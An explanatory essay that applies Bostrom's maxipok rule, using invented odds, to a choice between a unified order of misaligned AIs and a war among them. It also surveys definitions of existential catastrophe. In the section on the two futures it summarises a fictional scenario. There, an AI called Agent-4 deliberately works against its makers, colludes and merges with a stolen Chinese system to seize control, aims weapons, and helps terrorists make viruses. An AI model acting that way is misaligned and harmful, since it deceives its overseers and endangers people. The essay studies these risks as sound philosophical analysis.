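# Maxipok and the choice between AI war and AI unification

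## The maxipok rule and the two AI futures

Maxipok is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb for decisions that affect humanity's long-term future: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule becomes hard to apply when every option is bad, as in a choice between two futures in which people have lost control of powerful AI systems. In the first, the systems form a single lasting order that holds effectively all power, and humanity has almost no chance of flourishing. In the second, the systems fight one another, and humanity has a small chance of flourishing.

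Choosing between the two futures means judging which is preferable, or acting in a way that makes one of them more likely. Nobody is likely to face a single decision between them, but a government that decides whether to concentrate AI development in one project may shift the odds. Nearly everyone wants neither future, but people can still have a view about which is worse.

### Where the rule comes from

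Bostrom (2002) first stated maxipok in *Existential Risks*, near the end of a long survey of ways humanity's future might go wrong. The rule was to "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning one without an "existential disaster". He worried partly that altruists put too much effort into "feel-good projects" and neglect existential risks because those risks are abstract and do not yet hurt anyone.

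A year later, Bostrom put the point more strongly, arguing that utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk should make existential risk their "priority number one, two, three and four". MacAskill and Assadi (2026) recount this in *Beyond Existential Risk*, a critique of maxipok.

The standard version of the rule dates from 2013. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom tells the reader to "Maximise the probability of an 'OK outcome'", which he defines as "any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe". The wording differs little from the 2002 version, but the 2002 paper also called maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning one that settles for good enough, and the 2013 paper omits that phrase. The term "OK" still conveys the idea. The rule divides futures into acceptable and unacceptable ones and counts only the probability of an acceptable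 one, so a decent future and a magnificent one score the same.

The 2013 paper also explicitly limits the rule to "impersonal" moral action, meaning action out of concern for humankind as a whole, including people who do not exist yet. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead takes a "person-affecting" stance, which considers the interests of people now alive, and concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. This does not retract maxipok. Bostrom explains in the introduction that he had also planned an impersonal analysis but set it aside for length.

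### Why catastrophe outweighs other losses

Bostrom's argument for the rule starts from a simplified moral theory. It assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greatest difference is between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second would also destroy all the history that would have followed.

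To put a number on that history, Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Suppose an action lowers the risk of catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. Its expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability) is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people for certain. The figure of 10¹⁶ is his low one, since it ignores space settlement and minds that run on computers. One estimate that includes them comes to at least 10⁵⁴ years of subjective experience.

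The arithmetic depends on a moral theory that gives weight to merely possible people, and someone who gives them none will not accept it. Bostrom offers such readers other grounds. He cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks that people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project, which an existential catastrophe would end or drastically shrink. But it is the astronomical numbers that make the risk of catastrophe outweigh everything else. They imply that the deaths and misery of the people alive during an AI takeover or an AI war matter very little compared with the effect on everything that comes afterwards.

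### What Bostrom counts as a catastrophe

By Bostrom's definition, an existential catastrophe happens if intelligent life from Earth dies out too early or suffers the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in desirable ways, though other definitions exist. Humanity can therefore survive an existential catastrophe. Bostrom distinguishes four classes of these catastrophes, using two terms in specific senses. "Humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life in general, so it can include descendants who no longer belong to *Homo sapiens*. "Technological maturity" means a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

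| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity | A badly programmed superintelligence turns the solar system into a giant calculating device |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Civilization collapses and never recovers |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" | Machines without consciousness replace biological minds, leaving a rich world with arguably nobody in it |
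| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later events permanently ruin them | A mature civilization meets hostile extraterrestrials |

Flawed realization matters most for the choice between AI futures, and its definition depends mostly on the adverbs "irremediably" and "dismally". A flaw is irremediable if nobody can feasibly correct it afterwards. It is dismal if it allows only a small part of the value that the world could otherwise have contained, so the minds in a dismally flawed world need not be unhappy. Bostrom's examples include a vast population of minds that are far less happy than they could have been, and even one of very happy minds whose world lacks some other crucial ingredient.

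This makes the concept partly evaluative, as he acknowledges. An observer could establish extinction or stagnation from the facts alone, but calling a future dismally flawed requires judging what is valuable and how much of it is missing. He thinks some cases are still easy. If a small human population scrapes by miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, surrounded by powerful unused technology, nearly everyone would agree that this is an existential catastrophe unless somebody reverses it. It is harder to judge a future in which a small human population lives comfortably under the rule of machines.

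Both AI futures already have a place in Bostrom's lists. The 2002 paper used different classes: "bangs" for sudden extinction, "crunches" for human life that goes on with its potential permanently thwarted, "shrieks" for an advanced civilization that realizes only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable, and "whimpers" for one that gradually loses what people value. It classed a flawed superintelligence that takes over and pursues its mistaken goals as a shriek. In a footnote, Bostrom considered a flawed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. He had no doubt that this was an existential risk, but he was less sure which class it belonged to. It would be a shriek unless the machine was too limited to count as a form of advanced civilization itself.

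In the 2013 paper, Bostrom describes conflict as a route to flawed realization. Humanity might reach technological maturity and then split into competing factions that nobody can reunite. War between major powers could then erode humanity's long-term potential, as could harmful competition within a large population of machine intelligences. Bostrom therefore does not consider war acceptable merely because it prevents a takeover.

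### Two limits on the rule

Bostrom calls maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion, which other considerations can outweigh, because there are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He considers it useful for setting priorities. MacAskill and Assadi read it more strictly, as a claim about what should be the sole priority of people who care equally about all times, and they mainly attack this stricter claim.

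He also concedes that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial, all things considered, if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. Maxipok doesn't help in choosing between two futures that are both existential catastrophes, because it is based only on the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

The other limit separates maxipok from maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst case. People may confuse the two because both sound pessimistic. Bostrom objects to maximin because no action removes existential risk entirely. For example, a change in the state of the vacuum, triggered long ago in a remote galaxy, might wipe out the Earth at any moment. If every action could end in extinction, they all have the same worst case, and maximin reduces to choosing whatever brings the most benefit on the assumption that the end is near, which Bostrom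 illustrates with everybody partying.

Both the AI war and the unified order could end in human extinction, so someone who reasons by maximin would give no weight to the war's small chance of a much better outcome for humanity. For someone who follows maxipok, that chance can decide the choice between the two.

### The two futures

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals conflict with what its developers or humanity intend. The conflict can be slight, but the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, describes a serious case in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a detailed fictional scenario. Its central character is an American system named Agent-4, which is "adversarially misaligned", meaning that it has long-term goals at odds with those of its makers and deliberately works against them.

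A unified AI order is a lasting arrangement in which one AI system, or several acting together, holds effectively all power. Bostrom uses the broader term "singleton" for any world with a single independent agent at the highest level, including benign cases such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. The order discussed here is misaligned, and the AI Futures Project's scenario shows how it might begin. Chinese hackers steal a copy of Agent-4, and the leading Chinese system, Deep-1, contacts it. Both are misaligned and each has reason to expect betrayal, so they carry out something like a corporate merger, in which hundreds of thousands of copies of the two systems operate as one interdependent entity. In the scenario, an aligned American AI opposes them. Without that rival, the merged system could go on to run the world's data centres, factories and armies as a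 unified AI order.

Such an order need not look like a tyranny from day to day. Wu (2022) points out in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, that a ruling AI may still have powers it does not use.

AI conflict is war or destructive rivalry between powerful AI systems, none of which yet controls the world. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the rival AIs reach a deal, but if it collapses, Agent-4 and its Chinese partner try to take over and a world war breaks out. By that point, many governments have put Agent-4 in charge of aiming their drone swarms and cruise missiles, and it has helped terrorist groups start making viruses. One of the warring AIs in the scenario is on humanity's side, but this does not carry over to the choice between AI futures. If all the combatants are misaligned, none of them is fighting for humanity, and people can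 gain only from the side effects of a fight over something else.

Wu uses "multi-AI competition" to describe a calmer, fairly stable rivalry in which AI systems with different goals each hold part of the power and none can destroy or control the others. Wu argues that this is safer for humans than rule by a single AI, partly because one system may block another's attempt to exterminate humanity. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, likewise suggests that worlds with several powers tend to be safer than worlds with one. Both arguments lend some support to the assumed odds, but they are about divided power rather than open war, so they don't estimate how people would fare in a war.

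The definition of AI conflict includes the word "yet" because the conflict may not be permanent. Bostrom thinks a treaty or a conquest would probably end a war between major powers sooner or later. The AI scenarios tend to end in treaties. In one ending of AI 2027, an earlier scenario, the United States uses an aligned superintelligence to bargain with a misaligned Chinese one, which gets resources in deep space in return for cooperating. In the newer scenario, the rival AIs design another system, Consensus-1, to enforce their agreement, and it ends up running on most of the world's AI chips. If all the parties to such a deal were misaligned, the conflict would lead to a unified AI order. The small chance of flourishing after an AI war therefore depends on the war ending well.

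Flourishing means a future in which humanity and its descendants realize a large part of their potential. MacAskill and Assadi sketch a modest version, a "Common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people at any one time, free to live much as they like, on Earth or elsewhere. Disempowered survival means that humans live on, well or badly, but permanently lack control over the future and most of its resources. In the same paper, MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a misaligned superintelligence that takes power and keeps *Homo sapiens* in existence, much as people have conserved the giant panda. They class this as an existential catastrophe, but they also stipulate that the future in the example has almost no value. The example therefore cannot show whether the survival of a well-treated remnant would also be a catastrophe in a future that had more value.

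This leaves open which of the two futures a follower of maxipok should prefer and whether disempowered survival is an OK outcome. These questions are hard to separate because a unified AI order could leave almost no hope of flourishing and still be fairly likely to keep some humans alive.

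## What the rule recommends when the odds are given

Maxipok favours an AI conflict over a unified AI order only in combination with two further claims, one about value and one about the odds. The full argument runs as follows:

1. People acting out of concern for humanity as a whole should choose the option with the highest probability of an OK outcome.
2. Disempowered survival is not an OK outcome, and neither is extinction. Only flourishing is.
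3. Humanity is more likely to flourish after a conflict between misaligned AI systems than under a unified order of them.
4. So people should prefer the conflict.

The conclusion follows if flourishing, disempowered survival and extinction are the only possible outcomes. But Bostrom offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb, so the argument gives a reason to prefer conflict without proving that conflict is better. Many people would also reject the value judgement that disempowered survival is not OK, and the claim about which future gives humanity the better chance is a forecast about events that have never happened.

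Preferring war to unification doesn't mean wanting to start a war. If people had a third option, such as holding off on building the systems, maxipok would recommend it whenever it offered a better chance of flourishing than war. That condition is not hard to meet, because the chances are poor in both of these futures.

### An example with invented odds

Under the invented odds in this table, a single ruling order is more likely than a war to leave people alive, but a war is more likely to leave people with some control over their future.

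| Invented odds | Unified AI order | AI conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 0.1% | 2% |
| Disempowered survival | 70% | 35% |
| Extinction | 29.9% | 63% |
| **OK outcome on the flourishing reading** | 0.1% | 2% |
| **OK outcome on the survival reading** | 70.1% | 37% |

On the flourishing reading of maxipok, disempowered survival is not an OK outcome. Conflict then has a 2 per cent chance of an OK outcome and the unified order has a 0.1 per cent chance, so the rule recommends conflict.

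On the survival reading, any lasting human survival is an OK outcome, so disempowered survival counts along with flourishing. The unified order then has a 70.1 per cent chance of an OK outcome, compared with 37 per cent for conflict, so the rule recommends unification.

Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table, both follow maxipok, and still prefer opposite outcomes, because they disagree about whether it is a catastrophe for people to live on without power. That disagreement cannot be settled by forecasting.

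Someone unsure which reading is right needs a way to combine them. Bostrom thinks people should take moral uncertainty into account but leaves open how. One simple method is to assign each reading a probability of being right. If p is the probability that disempowered survival is OK, the chance of an OK outcome is 0.1 + 70p per cent under the unified order and 2 + 35p per cent in the conflict. These are equal when p is about 0.054, so anyone who gives the survival reading more than a 5.4 per cent chance of being right should favour unification. The method is open to dispute, partly because, like maxipok, it counts all OK outcomes equally. Still, with odds like these, the argument for conflict requires near certainty that disempowered survival is not OK.

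### Why the difference counts and the ratio doesn't

Choosing conflict raises the chance of flourishing from 0.1 to 2 per cent. Bostrom argues for maxipok by multiplying the value of the future by the change in the probability of getting it, so the gain of 1.9 percentage points matters, not the twentyfold increase. If V is the value of a flourishing future, choosing conflict gains (0.02 − 0.001) × V, or 0.019V. Raising the chance from 50 to 51.9 per cent would gain as much, although it would make flourishing less than 4 per cent likelier in relative terms. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.02 per cent would be another twentyfold increase, but would gain only a hundredth as much.

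The ratio doesn't mislead people who are only ranking two options, since the higher probability comes out ahead either way. It misleads when they compare the gain with what must be given up for it, or with what the same effort could achieve elsewhere. It can also mislead when a policy has uncertain results. Suppose one policy gives an even chance of the unified order, where the chance of flourishing is 0.1 per cent, or the conflict, where it is 2 per cent. Another policy guarantees a 1 per cent chance of flourishing. The gamble gives an overall chance of 1.05 per cent, so it is slightly better. Someone who averaged the proportional gains instead would rate the gamble as equivalent to a guaranteed 0.45 per cent and turn it down.

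A gain of 1.9 percentage points is small by everyday standards, but it amounts to 1.9 × 10¹⁴ expected lives even on Bostrom's low estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives.

### What the rule leaves out

Maxipok would still recommend conflict on the flourishing reading if war gave a 0.11 per cent chance of flourishing instead of 2. The rule sets no minimum gain and ignores any harm done to achieve it. In the example, choosing conflict raises the chance of extinction from 29.9 to 63 per cent, which is more than 17 percentage points for each point added to the chance of flourishing. With about eight billion people alive, that increase means some 2.6 billion more expected deaths, not counting deaths in a war that humanity survives.

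Those deaths don't change the recommendation. Extinction and disempowered survival are both failures on the flourishing reading, so moving probability from one to the other doesn't affect the score. A war that kills most people and then leads to flourishing also scores the same as a peaceful route to the same future.

Nor does it matter to the score whether people under AI rule live in comfort or in misery. MacAskill and Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk*, give a formula that captures part of what is missing. It divides the value of an action, compared with a baseline, into two parts:

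(Pₓ − P₀) × K₀ + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The subscript x marks the action and 0 marks the baseline. MacAskill and Assadi call the part before the plus sign "existential impact", because it comes from changing the probability of catastrophe, and the rest "trajectory impact", because it comes from changing how good the future is without one. Maxipok counts only existential impact. If the unified order is the baseline, the existential impact of choosing conflict is 0.019 × K₀. The trajectory impact depends on whether a flourishing civilization that grew out of a ruinous war would be better or worse than one that grew out of a unified order.

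Even this formula does not distinguish between catastrophes. On the flourishing reading, the probability of catastrophe is 99.9 per cent under the unified order and 98 per cent in the conflict. The rule also does not account for outcomes worse than extinction, a possibility that Bostrom raises in a footnote but does not explore.

### What happens if the bleak view is wrong

The figure of 0.1 per cent assumes that unified, misaligned AI systems with all the power would leave humanity almost no chance to flourish. That assumption might be mistaken. Bostrom warns that when an analysis gives an extremely small probability, the chance of a hidden flaw in the analysis may easily be larger than that probability.

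Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work this idea out in detail, using the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth as their test case. They point out that an expert's estimate is really the probability of an event given that the expert's argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

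In one illustration, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is unsound (¬A), and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

The same formula works for good events. Let X be flourishing under the unified order, and suppose someone has 10 per cent credence that the bleak view is mistaken. Suppose also that humanity would have a 30 per cent chance of flourishing if it is. Both figures are as invented as the rest. The overall chance of flourishing is:

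0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30% = 0.09% + 3% = 3.09%

This is more than the conflict's 2 per cent, so maxipok now favours the unified order even on the flourishing reading. Nearly all of the 3.09 per cent comes from the possibility of error, since the total would still have been 3 per cent if the original estimate had been zero.

If the 30 per cent stays fixed, the reversal requires a credence of about 6.4 per cent that the bleak view is mistaken. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of their papers if all of them faced as much scrutiny as the top journals do. Even the higher rate, used as the credence that the bleak view is mistaken, would raise the unified order's chance to only about 0.4 per cent. However, Ord and colleagues treat retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws. Biomedical papers also have data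 behind them, while an argument about how a superintelligent order would treat people has nothing comparable. A 10 per cent chance that such an argument is badly wrong seems, if anything, low.

Small chances of error also add up over a chain of reasoning. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, relied on an argument with around 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that an error rate of one in ten thousand per step would leave a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere, far more than the analysis's own risk estimate of below two in a billion per year.

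The bleak view depends on fewer claims, but they are much less certain. It requires at least that the ruling systems are misaligned, that they would not give people a substantial share of the future anyway, and that the order is permanent. Someone who is 97 per cent sure of each claim, with independent doubts, should be about 91 per cent sure of all three. If the chance of flourishing is again 30 per cent when the view is wrong, the probability of flourishing under the unified order is about 2.6 per cent, and the rule favours the order. With 98 per cent confidence in each claim, the probability falls to about 1.8 per cent, and the rule favours conflict again. A one-point change in confidence in each claim therefore reverses the recommendation, and it is doubtful that anyone can judge such claims that precisely.

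The calculation treats the 0.1 per cent as the chance of flourishing if the bleak view is right. But a careful forecaster might have already allowed for being wrong when giving the figure, and adding another 10 per cent of doubt would then count the same uncertainty twice. Anyone who takes the odds from somebody else needs to know whether they already include that doubt.

The survival reading is much less sensitive to this sort of error, because the unified order leads by 33.1 points. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the whole table is wrong, and that in this case the unified order always kills everyone and the war never does. The unified order would still lead by almost 20 points. The case for conflict rests on a lead of only 1.9 points, which a similar chance of error could reverse.

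### Would the same error help the conflict?

So far, allowing for the doubt has raised only the unified order's chance. But the conflict's 2 per cent is also a low estimate from an argument that could be wrong, and some mistakes would affect both futures.

Ord and colleagues consider a related objection, that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil because nobody can completely rule out that this would destroy the world. They reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the expected losses balance out. Similarly, a doubt that raises humanity's chances equally in both AI futures gives no reason to switch from one to the other.

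A mistake about misalignment would probably be of this shared kind, because if AI systems care more about people than the bleak view assumes, some of the systems fighting the war would care about people too. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein support their preference for several powers over one with a thought experiment in which each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with humanity. A single ruling AI would then have a one in ten chance of being an ally, while about a tenth of a large population of AIs would be allies. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that people could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AIs, and some allies among the combatants wouldn't remove that danger.

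Suppose these considerations cancel out, and humanity has a 30 per cent chance of flourishing in either future if the bleak view is mistaken. Humanity's overall chance of flourishing after conflict is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, and maxipok recommends conflict again. It would do so even if war were considerably more dangerous than the unified order when the bleak view is mistaken, because conflict then needs only a chance above 12.9 per cent, less than half the unified order's 30 per cent.

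Other mistakes would favour the unified order. Perhaps a ruler without rivals could give people a large share of the world with little loss and no danger to itself, whereas AIs at war would need every resource they could get. The conflict might then stay at 2 per cent while the unified order rose to 3.09.

Even generosity of this sort could help some survivors of a war between misaligned AIs, since the war may end in a unified order as generous as one that formed peacefully. As a rough estimate, if the odds of extinction stay as they are in the table, a 30 per cent chance of flourishing under the unified order means that people flourish in about 43 per cent of the cases in which they survive. Applying that proportion to the 35 per cent chance of disempowered survival after a war adds 15 points of flourishing to the original 2. The overall chance of flourishing after a conflict is then 0.9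 × 2% + 0.1 × 17% = 3.5%, slightly higher than under the unified order. But this assumes that all the survivors end up under a generous order. If fewer than about three quarters of them did, the chance would still be higher under the unified order.

The most obvious way the bleak view could be wrong is by overestimating how hostile AI systems are. Less hostile systems would be better for people in both futures, so the possibility of model error weakens the argument for conflict but does not clearly overturn it.

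The 2 per cent is also open to doubt, however. Ord and colleagues note that people who build a model with a desired result in mind are prone to reach it, and anyone who finds the unified order hopeless has a motive to see a little hope in the conflict. If there were an even chance that the 2 per cent was wishful thinking and the true figure was zero, the conflict's chance would fall to 1 per cent. On the flourishing reading, a credence of just over 3 per cent that the bleak view is mistaken, and mistaken only about the unified order, would then be enough to make unification the better choice.

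## What counts as existential catastrophe when prospects are already poor

In the calculations so far, an existential catastrophe is a way the whole future can turn out. People more often use the term for an event, such as an asteroid strike or an AI takeover, and whether an event is catastrophic depends partly on how much humanity had to lose beforehand. The difference rarely matters while humanity's prospects are good. Once a unified AI order has formed, however, whether maxipok recommends anything depends on which meaning is used.

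### Trapped, with a slight chance of escape

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord both define existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's potential. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) explains that losing this potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which can include a terrible world in which civilization is intact.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, show why a definition of existential catastrophe should cover more than extinction. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. The eruption causes the extinction, but the regime has already done most of the damage.

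Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change the story so that there is "only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape". Denying that the takeover is an existential catastrophe seems wrong, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent any other existential catastrophe. But calling it one seems odd if humanity does escape, because the loss of potential was not permanent after all. They conclude that potential isn't binary, and that the regime reduces it without eliminating it.

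A unified AI order that people might one day outlast raises the same puzzle. Such an order could be unusually durable because, as MacAskill and Assadi note in *Beyond Existential Risk*, digital agents can copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places and reload original versions to check that their goals have not drifted. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of that paper, replies that rational agents sometimes act at random, so a ruling AI's random actions might eventually end its rule. But the end of the order would not guarantee recovery. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, quotes Ord's view that dystopias must end eventually, but that extinction or collapse is then much more likely than a future in which humanity fulfils its potential.

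In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) surveys possible ways to define "potential" more precisely, starting with the value of the best future that remains possible. By this definition, an AI order with a 0.1 per cent chance of escape destroys no potential, since the best future is still possible. Even extinction might destroy none, because a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom.

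Potential might instead mean what humanity could expect if it followed the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this too, because many catastrophes consist of people behaving badly, and a dictatorship would not count as reducing potential if everyone is assumed to behave perfectly. Her objection is weaker when AI systems rule, at least if "humanity" excludes them, since powerless people might change very little even if they behaved perfectly.

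Another way to save the definition is to call a loss permanent whenever recovery is sufficiently unlikely. But Arepo points out that humanity's present chance of a great future is very hard to estimate and, on some assumptions, already low. By this standard, people might be living in an existential catastrophe now.

### Judging an event by what it does to humanity's prospects

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where value is whatever people care about and want in the world. Greaves thinks that "potential", properly understood, means the same thing.

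Suppose that only flourishing has value, and call that value V. Before the AI order forms, humanity has a 50 per cent chance of flourishing, so the future's expected value is 0.5V. Afterwards the chance is 0.1 per cent and the expected value is 0.001V, a loss of 99.8 per cent. Greaves suggests that a "large fraction" of expected value could reasonably mean 90 per cent or 50 per cent, and the loss exceeds both. The catastrophe therefore happens as soon as the order forms, even if everyone is still alive and comfortable.

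If the last hope of escape later disappears, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count a second existential catastrophe, though in the example it reduces expected value by only 0.001V. An event that lowered humanity's chances from 50 to 40 per cent before the order formed would cause a loss a hundred times as large, but it would probably not count, because it would remove only a fifth of the expected value. So when prospects are poor, whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe is a weak guide to how much value is at stake.

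Gradual losses cause a different problem. If 44 events in a row each remove 10 per cent of the remaining expected value, less than 1 per cent is left, although no single event was a catastrophe. Aird (2020) asks in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* whether a catastrophe has to be a specific event.

The definition fails if the expected future is worse than extinction. Greaves measures the lost fraction against a baseline in which humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. Suppose that baseline has a value of 0 and the future under the AI order has an expected value of −10. With a threshold of 90 per cent, an event is a catastrophe if it causes a loss greater than 90 per cent of −10, which is −9. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, so it counts as a catastrophe. An event that improves matters by 5 causes a loss of −5, so it counts too. Greaves avoids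 this by assuming that extinction would be enormously bad, and she says that people who disagree would need another benchmark.

The researcher Anders Sandberg points out another problem in *Existential risk and hope*, a blog post about Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definitions. Expected value may be infinite or undefined, in which case nobody can say what fraction of it is lost. He suggests comparing the whole range of outcomes and their probabilities instead. This works in the simple example without putting a number on V, because a 2 per cent chance of flourishing is better than a 0.1 per cent chance of the same outcome.

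Greaves's preferred definition requires the loss of expected value to be permanent. This excludes an imaginary case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people, who leave no descendants, and life later returns to normal. Grilo (2024), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a commentary with the same title as her paper, welcomes the requirement because it also excludes extinctions after which another intelligent species evolves. If a repeat of the impact that killed the dinosaurs wiped out humanity, Grilo estimates a 0.05 per cent chance that no such species would evolve. That figure relies on very rough assumptions about how fast intelligence evolves. Grilo also makes an exception for extinction caused by a malevolent AI, which would probably keep control of the future. An AI war that destroyed the AIs along with humanity might therefore be less likely to cause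 a permanent loss than human extinction under a unified AI order.

But "permanent" has to describe the prospects at the time of the event. If it described what eventually happens, an escape would mean the loss was not permanent, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord's puzzle would arise again.

### When a war counts as a "eucatastrophe"

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also define the opposite of an existential catastrophe, an "existential eucatastrophe", as an event that leaves much more expected value than there was before. Their examples include the origin of life. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

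Now suppose war breaks out between the AIs that make up the order and raises humanity's chance of flourishing from 0.1 to 2 per cent. Expected value rises twentyfold, from 0.001V to 0.02V. This makes the war an existential eucatastrophe, even if it kills billions of people.

Most people would find that description grotesque, but the definition does allow the deaths to count toward the value of the outcome. They hardly affect the total, because on Bostrom's low estimate of future lives, a gain of 1.9 percentage points is worth about 24,000 times the lives of everyone now alive. Someone who still objects is objecting to adding up lives in this way, or to justifying mass killing by a good enough expected result. Those are serious objections, but they apply to any theory that ranks actions purely by expected value, however the war is described.

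The word misleads in two ways. It suggests a happy ending, although the war leaves a 98 per cent chance that humanity never flourishes. It also hides how much the verdict depends on humanity's prospects before the war. If the same war had broken out before any order formed, and lowered the chance of flourishing from 50 to 2 per cent, it would have destroyed 96 per cent of expected value and been an existential catastrophe.

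The example also assumes that only flourishing has value. Under the invented odds used earlier, people survive without power in 70 per cent of cases under the order and in 35 per cent after a war. If surviving without power is worth more than about 1.7 per cent as much as flourishing, the war does not even double expected value.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord say people should seek eucatastrophes just as they should avoid catastrophes. Greaves is more cautious. She finds it helpful to describe an unlikely escape from a dictatorship as a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe, because this makes clear that the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice to avoid and that its effects turned out much less bad than expected. Whether the concept is useful in practice depends on whether there are plausible eucatastrophes that people can do something about, and she leaves that question open.

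She also shows that the term "existential hope" is often redundant. If a good future and a bad one both have a substantial chance, making the good one more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. The two differ when one of the futures is already close to certain. This is the case under the AI order, where everyone expects a failure to flourish and flourishing would be a dramatic change. So the concept is most useful when prospects are poor, which is also when it can apply to a war.

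### Which probabilities to use

Any definition based on expected value depends on which kind of probabilities it uses. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say only that they mean objective ones. If the probabilities were whatever a person believed, that person becoming more pessimistic about humanity's future could count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves, who considers the alternatives in detail, prefers "evidential" probabilities, those that the available evidence supports, whether or not anyone works them out correctly.

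This still leaves a problem with bad news. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly used AI to make its rule permanent, while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. If they discover the truth, their evidence will support a much worse view of the future. But the disaster happened earlier, when the dictatorship took over.

Greaves's solution, which she calls "counterfactual imaging", is to consider what an event would cause and set aside what it would reveal. Suppose that people under an AI order have evidence for a 10 per cent chance that it has a fatal weakness, and that they would flourish if it did. They then find a convincing document showing that it has none. If they update on the document, their chance of flourishing falls from 10 per cent to almost zero. Under counterfactual imaging, they instead take each way the world might be, keep its original probability, imagine the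 document turning up in it, and change only what the document would cause. The document would not repair a weakness, so the chance stays at 10 per cent and the discovery is not a catastrophe.

The method also matters for the war. If AIs that seemed united start fighting, people learn that the order was less stable than they thought. Part of the rise from 0.1 to 2 per cent might reflect that discovery, and only the part that the fighting itself causes would count towards a eucatastrophe.

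Greaves also considers using objective chances, the kind President Kennedy had in mind when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". A secretly permanent dictatorship has almost no objective chance of ending, whatever people believe about it. But physics, psychology and political science might give different chances for the same event, and it is hard to decide which level of description to use. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities because they avoid this complication, but she thinks using objective chances is also reasonable.

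One reason to prefer objective chances is what Greaves calls the "problem of old catastrophes". Once everyone knows that an AI order has formed, their evidence already includes that fact, so supposing that it has formed doesn't lower expected value any further. Judged by that evidence, the order is not a catastrophe. Her most direct answer is to judge the event by the evidence people had before it happened.

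### Judging by how things turn out

Existential catastrophe can also be defined by its results. Greaves considers a definition on which an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value that humanity's future would actually have had. The three definitions differ most clearly if people escape.

| Definition | People never escape the AI order | People escape and flourish |
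|---|---|---|
| Loss of potential | Catastrophe | Unclear, because the loss was drastic but not permanent |
| Loss of most expected value | Catastrophe when the order forms | Catastrophe when the order forms, then a eucatastrophe |
| Loss of value as things turn out | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

When the order forms, someone who judges by results can say only that there is a 99.9 per cent chance that a catastrophe has occurred. On this view, trivial acts can also be catastrophes. Greaves imagines that helping somebody cross the road changes who is born and so leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later. She finds it a little strange to call the help a catastrophe, but thinks this implication may be harmless. Nobody could have foreseen the effect, and refusing to help was just as likely to end in disaster.

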